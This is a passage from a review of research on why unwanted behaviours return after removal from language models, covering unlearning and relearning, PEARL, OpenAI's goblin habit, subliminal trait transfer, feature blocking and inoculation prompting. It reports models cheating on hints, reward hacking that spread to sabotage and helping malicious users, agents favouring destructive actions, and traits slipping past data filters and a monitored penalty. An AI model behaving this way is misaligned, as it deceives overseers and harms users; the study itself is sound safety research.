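If this account is right, unlearning should last longer when it avoids the strong directions. On questions about computer security, the original model scored 57.6%. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, but the relearning test brought it back to 54.6%. Avoiding the strong directions barely helped on its own, as the score after relearning was still 53.9%. The best result was 31.6%, which came from combining this step with a different removal method and an existing technique that filters the training updates. Those two techniques gave 37.2% without it. The account therefore seems to describe a real effect, but most of the improvement came from the other two techniques.

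Knowledge that survives unlearning in a model's weights resembles antibody left in the tissues after plasma exchange. The usual measurement misses it, and the measured level can rise again without new production. The tests for the two are also similar. Biesenbach and colleagues took an extra blood sample between sessions to distinguish antibody returning from the tissues from newly produced antibody. Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some of the facts and test it on the others, which distinguishes recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. But antibody flows out of the tissues by itself, while hidden knowledge returns only with further training. Repeated exchange also drains the tissues, whereas repeating an unlearning method may keep missing the same part of the weights.

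### Concepts that return in a new place

A model can also quickly relearn something it has truly lost if the new training data contain examples of it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied small models that label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, the overall labelling score (F1, which combines missed names and false alarms) fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the original training data.

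The concept had moved. Before the cut, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, and afterwards a layer nearer the middle did. The neurons that took over had generally responded to related words before the cut. One had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Damascus", "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

The retraining data contained many labelled place names, so the model was relearning rather than recovering something hidden. Neurons with related meanings probably helped it relearn faster. The results for another model, DistilGPT2, are harder to interpret. Removing its place-name neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The neurons ranked highest in that model were evidently not the ones that mattered most.

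### Drift back towards pretraining

Another explanation is that further training pulls a model back towards whatever it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiff spring stretches little and the soft one stretches a lot. Here the stiffness is the amount of data:

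|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the smaller set that taught the model to behave well, and each Δ is how much worse the model fits the corresponding set after a disturbance. If D₁ is 10,000 times as large as D₂, the model's fit to D₂ worsens 10,000 times as much as its fit to D₁. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds the intuition that more thorough safety training is like stretching a spring further, so the model returns to its earlier behaviour faster.

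Ji and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the good examples started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining. In a separate experiment, training a model back towards an earlier version of itself gave a lower loss than training it forward in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes less than 1%.

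The theory is weaker than the experiments. It assumes the model fits all its datasets at once, whereas developers train in stages and the later stages don't include the pretraining data. The experiments also have a gap, because the second round of data consisted of bad examples. The decline might reflect what the model learned from those examples rather than a pull towards pretraining.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains the rebound without giving pretraining a special role. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the new data and, because probabilities add up to 1, must lower the probability of the model's current answers. In the paper's simplest case, this downward push on a type of answer grows with its total probability and with the sum of the squares of the token probabilities within it. That sum is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens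 and 0.01 for a hundred, so a narrow behaviour is easier to dislodge than a varied one.

On this account, strongly misbehaving models are as unstable as strongly well-behaved ones. Good behaviour can also leave hidden traces after later training weakens it. Huang and colleagues found that models relearned such behaviour faster than they had first learned it.

The two accounts differ on what should happen to a bad habit that came from fine-tuning. If training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, unrelated training should restore the habit only to the level it had in the original model, and should weaken any habit that the original model lacked.

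### Two models trained to misbehave

The most direct evidence on harmful habits comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained two kinds of misbehaving model, removed the misbehaviour in several ways, and then trained the models further. They mostly used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

The first kind of model learned to cheat by following hints. It was trained on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. A hint might be a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen E, or a line of grading code that accepted only E. To measure the cheating, He and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often adding one switched its answer to the hinted option. The rate was 26.1% in the original model and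 70.3% after training.

The second kind misbehaved without any cue. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For instance, when a user said they were bored, it suggested trying expired medicines. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples is called emergent misalignment. Another AI model classified 29.5% of its answers to a set of open questions as misaligned.

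Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer, lowered the cheating model's hint-following to 5.9%. Gradient ascent only lowered it to 44.7%. GRPO lowered it to 6.6%. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely.

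### PEARL: training recovery from partly bad answers

GRPO becomes less effective at removing a behaviour once the model mostly behaves well, because nearly all its answers to a question then earn the same reward and there is little left to compare. The model therefore gets little practice at what to do when an answer has already started to go wrong, a situation that further training can create.

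He and colleagues designed a variant, PEARL, to supply the practice. They first collect bad answers from the misbehaving model. During training, they cut such an answer off at a random point and have the model continue from there, and they also have it answer the question from the beginning. A continuation earns +1 if it reaches the right option and −1 if it reaches the planted one. The score that drives the training is

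A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for continuations from the same starting point. If three continuations recover and one does not, the three score about +0.6 and the fourth about −1.7. Only the model's own continuation counts towards the update, so the training does not reinforce the bad opening. Because the comparison is separate for each starting point, easy starts do not drown out the hard ones.

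PEARL lowered hint-following to 2.0% and gave the highest accuracy of all the methods, both with and without hints.

### How long the removal lasted

He and colleagues then trained the repaired models either on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning unrelated to hints or on examples of the original cheating. The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's hint-following rate as a percentage.

| Removal method | After removal | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
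|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

The unrelated examples are the better test for hidden remains of the behaviour, because they do not teach cheating. Training on them roughly doubled hint-following for all three methods, so PEARL's advantage there comes mostly from its lower starting point. Its advantage is clearer after 2,000 cheating examples, when hint-following rose by 20 points, compared with 30 for supervised fine-tuning.

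The original model, which nobody had taught to cheat, followed hints 26.1% of the time. After unrelated training, even the model with supervised fine-tuning followed them less than half as often. Its rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1%, about a quarter of the way back to the original model's rate but only 8% of the way back to the cheating model's. The rise could be the return of a tendency that existed before the experiment began.

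The results for the second kind of model support the same explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples cut its misaligned answers to about 4%, and PEARL cut them to 1% or less. Unrelated training did not bring them back, and in the model that had received supervised fine-tuning, the rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. The original model rarely gave misaligned answers, so a drift towards its behaviour would reduce them and increase hint-following, and both happened. He and colleagues did not design the experiment to test that explanation, and two behaviours are too few to establish it.

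Results on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, were less favourable to PEARL. After 500 cheating examples, hint-following was about 7.5% with both supervised fine-tuning and PEARL, but after 2,000 examples it was lower with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which addressed the hints directly. GRPO alone failed on this model, leaving hint-following at 74.8%. Training on the unrelated reasoning examples then lowered it to 5.2%, so further training can also remove a bad habit by accident.

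PEARL's advantage was clearest against the broad misbehaviour. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, misaligned answers reached 14.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% with GRPO, but stayed below 2% with PEARL. PEARL generates more answers per question than ordinary GRPO, so He and colleagues also tested GRPO with the same number. Misaligned answers still ended at 1.5%, compared with 0.12% for a matching version of PEARL.

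The AI model that graded these answers had also supplied PEARL's reward, so the model repaired by PEARL might just have learned to give answers that this grader scored highly. Three other AI graders gave the same ranking. They also graded the original model as it trained on the insecure code, which provides the baseline that a relearning test needs. After 18,000 examples, the original model gave misaligned answers 29% to 32% of the time, compared with 13% to 17% for the model repaired by supervised fine-tuning and 0.5% or less for the one repaired by PEARL. If the repairs had only hidden the misaligned behaviour, the repaired models should have been easier to corrupt than the original. They were harder to corrupt, perhaps because the safety examples had taught them a competing habit.

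## Behaviour that returns because training keeps producing it

A developer can remove a behaviour completely and still see it in the next version of a model, because the reward or data that taught it is still in use. The behaviour does not have to survive in the weights, as it does when removal only hides it. This makes it a closer parallel to chronic autoimmune disease than hidden behaviour is, because in that disease plasma cells keep making the antibody after plasma exchange.

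### Goblins in OpenAI's models

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI explained the cause in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, and staff found the first clue to the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the increase was larger.

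At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One of them, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (text the model receives before the conversation starts) with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt explained only part of this, so staff also examined the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. If these words had made no difference to the reward, the figure would have been around half.

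Training applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of creatures became more common with the prompt, they also increased without it, by nearly the same proportion. All the personalities share one set of weights, so a habit learned under one prompt can easily appear under another.

The habit also entered the fine-tuning data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. When OpenAI staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. They also found irrelevant mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were relevant. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards playful answers, some of those answers mention creatures, and the model is then trained on them.

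In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The weights had not changed, but the prompt that drew out most of the mentions was gone, so one would expect a fall of about two thirds based on the figures above. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

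### Which of OpenAI's measures reached the source

OpenAI's quickest remedy for GPT-5.5 was an instruction in the prompt for Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the prompt told the model twice not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". An instruction like this works only while it is in the prompt, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who like the creatures. Retiring the personality also removed a prompt without changing the model.

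The other two measures affect only models that OpenAI trains afterwards. Dropping the reward that favoured creatures removes the original source. Filtering creature words out of the training data removes the source if the dataset is fixed. If developers keep adding new model answers to the dataset, they have to keep filtering, so the filtering counts as suppression of production.

The habit was harmless, and this is one company's account of its own models. OpenAI reconstructed the cause afterwards and doesn't report testing it by training two copies of a model, one with the suspect reward and one without. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights. If it did, some of the goblins may have come from those weights rather than the new data.

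The account appeared too early to show whether the measures worked. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing firm Graphite, dates the overuse of goblins to GPT-5.1 through 5.5, which suggests that it ended there. But the study also compared articles by AI models with human articles on the same topics, and found about 3,700 words and phrases that GPT-6 Astra overuses, slightly more than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models shared only 45% of the habits found across both. For example, Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Removing the source of one verbal habit evidently does little to prevent others.

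### Models trained on their own answers

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested a loop like the one OpenAI describes. They gave small open-weight models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and general misalignment. Each model then wrote answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the next model on them. They started every round from a fresh copy of the original model, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the data.

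The traits mostly persisted or faded. One of them, a mystical and effusive tone, held steady for at least 20 rounds when there were enough examples per round. Deleting a model therefore does not get rid of a trait if the model's answers are used to train its replacement.

Growth was rare and fragile in this kind of training. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but died out when the first model had learned it from 26. Roe and colleagues repeated that experiment ten times with the same first model and different random choices afterwards, and the trait did not grow in any of the repeats.

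With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. Each training example in this method is a pair of answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The researchers always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's, as if users liked whatever was newest, and they continued each round from the latest weights. The models stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became very short. When each round started again from the original model, growth mostly disappeared.

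Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to what the training rewards. Imitation trains each model to match the previous model's behaviour and tends to fall slightly short, whereas the preference pairs push each model further from the original. This suggests that reusing answers could keep the goblins appearing in OpenAI's models, but that a reward caused their increase from version to version. However, the experiment used much smaller models than OpenAI's and far less training data.

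A simplified equation shows how the two parts combine:

h′ = a · h + r

The model is h′ = ah + r, where h is how often one version of a model shows a habit, h′ is how often the next version does, a is the share that survives copying, and r is what the reward adds each time. If a is less than 1, the frequency settles at r / (1 − a). This is the discrete-time version of the antibody equation, with r as production and 1 − a as the breakdown rate.

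Suppose 90% of a habit survives copying from one version to the next, and the reward adds 2 percentage points each time. The habit settles at 20% of answers. If developers filter it out of the data once but keep the reward, it returns to 10% after seven versions. It is also at about 10% after seven versions if they drop the reward but leave the old answers in the data. Filtering the data and dropping the reward together ends the habit in the next version. OpenAI did both, but the calculation assumes that a filter can find every example that carries the habit.

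### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can miss a trait because the data show no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
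3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than the original model did. The same thing happens with harmful behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

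In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to be copies of the same model or closely matched ones. The reason is easiest to see when both start from identical weights and the teacher differs by a small change, Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by η JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

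Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student moves partly towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but never away, because a square can't be negative. This holds whether the input is about cats or numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result, but it does not guarantee that the student moves noticeably.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its number lists, then repeated the process with each student as the next teacher. When asked to choose an animal, the fine-tuned teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the first generation, each generation mentioned owls about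 90% as often as the one before, on average.

That rate is probably too high for a typical chain. Vo and colleagues ran three chains and chose two of them because their teachers produced many usable lists. Two of the eight teachers they examined wrote so much text besides numbers that the filter discarded about 98% of their answers.

The tenth-generation students mentioned owls only when given the system prompt. Even without it, though, their activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. Adding a student's shift to the original model's activations made that model mention owls in 19% of its answers, also without the system prompt. Testing only a model's answers could therefore miss a trait it still carries.

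Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable way for traits to spread. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A liking for eagles passed on strongly when the size of the correction, called its rank, was 64, but weakly when it was 8. The effect weakened again at very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

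Their results suggest that accidental transfer is less likely, particularly for developers who train all the weights. But LoRA is popular because it needs fewer computing resources, and the effect also occurred in models that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

Askin and colleagues found that harmful behaviour can transfer between models in a way that filtering cannot prevent. Student models wrote their own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. The students still became misaligned, more so than students trained on the teacher's answers. The choice of data affected how much misalignment was transferred, and the teacher determined which kinds of request it affected most. Because the teacher is the source of the misalignment in this setting, developers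 can stop the transfer only by using a different teacher.

Filtering also failed in an experiment on agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers used a keyword filter to clean the records of a teacher that favoured destructive actions. Another AI model then checked the records for meaning and removed only one of 1,200. Students' rate of destructive behaviour was 35.5% without this second check and 41.8% with it. The increase is probably noise, since results varied widely between runs, but there is no sign that the check helped.

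### Filtering by word

OpenAI filtered its data for creature words. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, studied what happens to a trait when a model can't use such words. They told a model to love snails and asked it to continue a list of numbers. When they banned digits, it wrote "Snail". When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

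Bans on less obvious features, such as a digit that the model used slightly too often in one position, had a similar effect. Across two models, 16 traits and six formats, banning the most overused feature caused a new overused feature to appear in 102 of 192 cases. This never happened in 24 trials with models that had no trait.

These bans applied while the model was writing, so it had to replace the banned text with something else. A filter on finished examples only deletes them and does not push the trait into new words. The students' results are more directly relevant to filtering. Under the broadest ban, students picked up only about a quarter as much of the trait, although the teachers' lists still differed almost as much as before. A broad filter can therefore reduce transfer substantially without stopping it.

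How the teacher acquired the trait also mattered. A model that had learned its preference for an animal through fine-tuning, instead of from its prompt, mainly tended to write the first fragment of the animal's name, and banning that fragment was enough. Kim and Choi did not test traits that came from a reward. OpenAI found mentions of raccoons and ogres as well as goblins, which seems more like a general preference for odd creatures than for one word, so banning a list of words might miss some of it.

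### Repeated misalignment and realignment

If the training data produce the harmful behaviour, switching the data back and forth should switch the behaviour too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. They fine-tuned it on reckless answers to 6,000 questions about money, then on sound answers to the same questions, then on the reckless answers again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another AI model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

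The first results wrongly suggested that a brief correction could give a model lasting protection against the data that had corrupted it. Training on risky advice quickly made the model misaligned on other subjects, but about 40 sound examples realigned it, and it then appeared to stay aligned through the second round of risky advice.

The sound answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the risky data misaligned the model again, and the apparently rapid cure largely disappeared. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They do not establish why length mattered, but each token in an answer contributes to the training loss, so longer answers may have given the model more training in good behaviour.

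Fine-tuning can realign a misaligned model. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers from twelve combinations of subject and task, and most combinations reduced misalignment almost to zero, even when they were unrelated to the data that had caused it. But Rao and colleagues' corrected experiment undermines the idea that a realigned model stays aligned when the bad data return.

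The models that He and colleagues repaired, by contrast, were harder to corrupt with insecure code than the original model. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be harder to corrupt than before and still be corrupted by enough bad data. But Rao and colleagues' first result also looked like resistance until they matched the lengths, so any claim that a repair protects a model needs the same check.

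## Methods that keep a model from learning the behaviour again

Developers sometimes have to train a model on material they know is partly bad, because they can't separate the bad examples from the useful ones or don't know how to close a loophole in a reward. They can keep the data or reward and change the training so that the model doesn't pick up the behaviour. Like a maintenance drug, this works only while it is in use, so developers need it in every round of training that uses the bad material. The alternative is to remove the source of the behaviour, either by taking the material out before training or by producing a model whose weights do not hold the behaviour.

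Most tests of the maintenance measures use emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The aim is for the model to learn the narrow task without misbehaving elsewhere. Even when the task is to give bad financial advice, a method scores worse if the model stops giving it, because a useless method that prevented all learning would also prevent misalignment.

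### Blocking internal features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, add a penalty to the training loss that holds down the internal features behind emergent misalignment. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 layers. The individual numbers in a layer's activations mean little. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate small network, approximates the whole list as a sum of features:

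h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, d₁ is the direction of feature 1, and z₁ is how strongly that feature is present. Only a few of the tens of thousands of features are active on any one token, which makes them easier to interpret than the raw activations.

To find the features that matter, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice until it was broadly misaligned. They then compared it with the original at layer 20, in three steps:

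1. They ran both models on 44 test prompts and kept the features whose average strength had risen or fallen most.
2. They pushed the original model's activations along each feature's direction to see whether it began to misbehave, and pushed the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it improved. This separated features that cause the misbehaviour from features that merely accompany it.
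3. They varied the strength of the push and ranked the remaining features by how much they changed the behaviour before too many answers became incoherent.

They kept 20 features and fine-tuned the original model again with a new loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_block

L_block = average of [ Σ₊ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ₋ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. For each of the 20 features, z is its strength in the model being trained, and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. Σ₊ sums over the features that had become stronger in the misaligned model, Σ₋ sums over those that had become weaker, and the average is over the tokens of the training answers. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

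The penalty is one-sided. Suppose a feature in the first group has a strength of 1.0 in the original model. If training raises it to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25, and if training lowers it to 0.6, there is no penalty. Training can change the model in every other way without penalty, including in features outside the 20.

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of prompts misaligned. Setting λ to 1,000 cut this to 21%. Setting it to 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after layer 20, however, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its normal level.

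Ustaomeroglu and Qu also blocked the same 20 features from the financial model while fine-tuning on bad examples from six domains, including law, education and computer code. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task was 4.14% lower. A larger set of 42 features did somewhat better.

Two checks suggest that these particular features matter. Blocking randomly chosen features did not have the same effect, and neither did blocking these features with their directions shuffled. No single feature seems to be responsible, though. Misalignment dropped sharply once about 13 were blocked, but blocking only the last three of those 13 had little effect.

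### How misalignment returned under the block

Those results came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It reached about 32% in one model trained for two passes with λ at 3,000. The blocking penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again, and a developer could not have detected the misalignment by monitoring the penalty alone.

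They considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning during the longer training, so that the penalty no longer suppressed what it was meant to. The later layers, which the penalty does not reach, might have learned to produce the bad behaviour independently. Or the layers up to layer 20 might have developed other features with the same effect.

The evidence against a change of meaning is indirect. The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 accurately, which it probably would not have done if the model's internal representation had shifted a lot. The later layers were easier to rule out, because misalignment came back even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all of them.

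Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran a further test to narrow down where the misbehaviour arose. As the misaligned model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model at every generated token, and left the later layers unchanged. Misaligned answers fell to zero, no answers were incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. The later layers therefore could not produce the misbehaviour from the original model's activations, so the signal must have arisen at or before layer 20.

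They then repeated the search for features on this model and found new ones at layer 20 that could switch misbehaviour on and off. On average, the 20 most promising had about 60% of the effect of the original ones. Blocking a larger set of 100 features, drawn from the candidates of both searches, kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. This fits the third explanation but is not conclusive, because blocking more features generally suppresses more misalignment, wherever the features come from.

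The model was still being trained on bad advice, and the penalty blocked only the first way it had learned to give that advice. Treatments against antibodies can leave a similar gap, because CAR-T cells that recognise CD19 spare the plasma cells that lack it. But those plasma cells existed before the treatment, whereas the model may have learned a second way because the first was blocked.

### Supplying the trait from outside

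Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed an approach in *Persona Vectors* that seems backwards at first. They estimate the direction in a model's activations that goes with a trait, such as flattery or inventing facts, and add it while the model is being fine-tuned:

h′ = h + c · v

where v is the direction, called a persona vector, and c is the strength. The push makes the model show the trait, so it already fits the bad examples better and training has less reason to write the trait into the weights. After training, the developers stop adding the vector. They call this preventative steering.

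In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on a common side effect of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events too recent to be in its earlier training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but the model also became more likely to make things up. Training on a new true fact resembles training on an invented one, because the model would not have stated either before.

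When preventative steering was strong enough to bring invention back to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the vector each time the model runs reduced invention by the same amount but lowered accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering did not affect scores on a test of general knowledge, and steering during training on harmless data did not noticeably lower them either. The main drawback was therefore the loss of about one new fact in seven.

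Results were weaker when the training data were full of the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of flattery or fabrication, which raised the trait to 89% to 100% on their scale. At the highest steering strength they tried, fabrication still scored 70% to 95% and flattery 28% to 76%. They steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all layers, which may explain part of the difference.

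Steering also had an unintended effect on how often the models complied with harmful requests. On a standard set of such requests, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on invented answers complied 72% of the time without steering and 4% with the strongest steering. Tang and colleagues suspect that steering mostly counteracted damage from the training data. With the flattery vector, however, compliance in the Llama model rose from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small changes may be noise, but steering with a vector for one trait evidently affects others.

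### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting applies the same logic through a written instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Developers add the instruction to the training examples and leave it out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without the instruction, though still often in capitals.

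Their explanation is that the instruction makes the answer less surprising. If a model gives the first token of a bad answer a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. If an instruction raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.69, so training changes the weights less. The changes that remain can tie the bad answer to the instruction instead of making the model generally worse.

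The wording has to describe the behaviour. In Tan and colleagues' tests with insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most emergent misalignment, and so did a description of code with subtle errors. A similar instruction that mentioned code but not errors did not. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct reduced flattery after training, but telling it to "respond" that way was much less effective.

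Wichers and colleagues also trained a small model entirely on programs that passed the one visible test but were otherwise wrong. When trained with a suitable instruction, the model wrote more correct programs than before, presumably because it had still learned to write valid code. Their early experiments suggest that the protection weakens with more training steps, as it did with BLOCK-EM. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original interpretation of the instruction.

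Anthropic tested the method in reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers taught a model how to cheat on some of the company's real coding tasks, then trained it on those tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. When one line of the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, this broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts.

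Khalifa reports a cleaner separation in a small arithmetic exercise, where two models cheated almost every time during reinforcement learning with an added instruction and almost never after it was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The instruction as a trigger

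Because the model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction, anyone who types the instruction can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that a much weaker cue can also bring it back. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The trained model behaved well without a system prompt but, unlike the original model, gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called it a "maximally truth-seeking AI".

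In another test, the data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question asked for a particular format. Without inoculation, it gave his name 31% of the time in that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies of the model almost never gave his name without the instruction, but gave it nearly every time when the instruction was restored. In some copies, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the name. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the problem varies with the prompt's wording.

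The risk seems smaller when a model trains on answers it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, restoring the instruction made 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned when it had trained on its own text, and 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. Similar but harmless prompts had no effect after training on its own text. Training on self-written answers did not help Qwen3-32B, so developers cannot rely on it.

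Diluting bad data with good data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in the form of code. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. A model trained first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations, gave misaligned answers to the code-like prompts 0.41% of the time.

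Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger unavailable to users. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. They used about a thousand pairs of answers, with and without the bad trait, and trained until the token stood for the trait. They then used the token as the inoculation instruction and deleted it before release. Users can't type the deleted token because their text can only contain the remaining ones.

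The new token was compared with an English instruction on three models of around 30 billion weights, after training on reckless advice. Where the comparison was informative, typing the English instruction led to misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time in models inoculated with that instruction, and at most 8% of the time in models inoculated with the new token. The token also worked against reward hacking, but failed against flattery and harassment. One model lost part of the useful behaviour that the same data was meant to teach.

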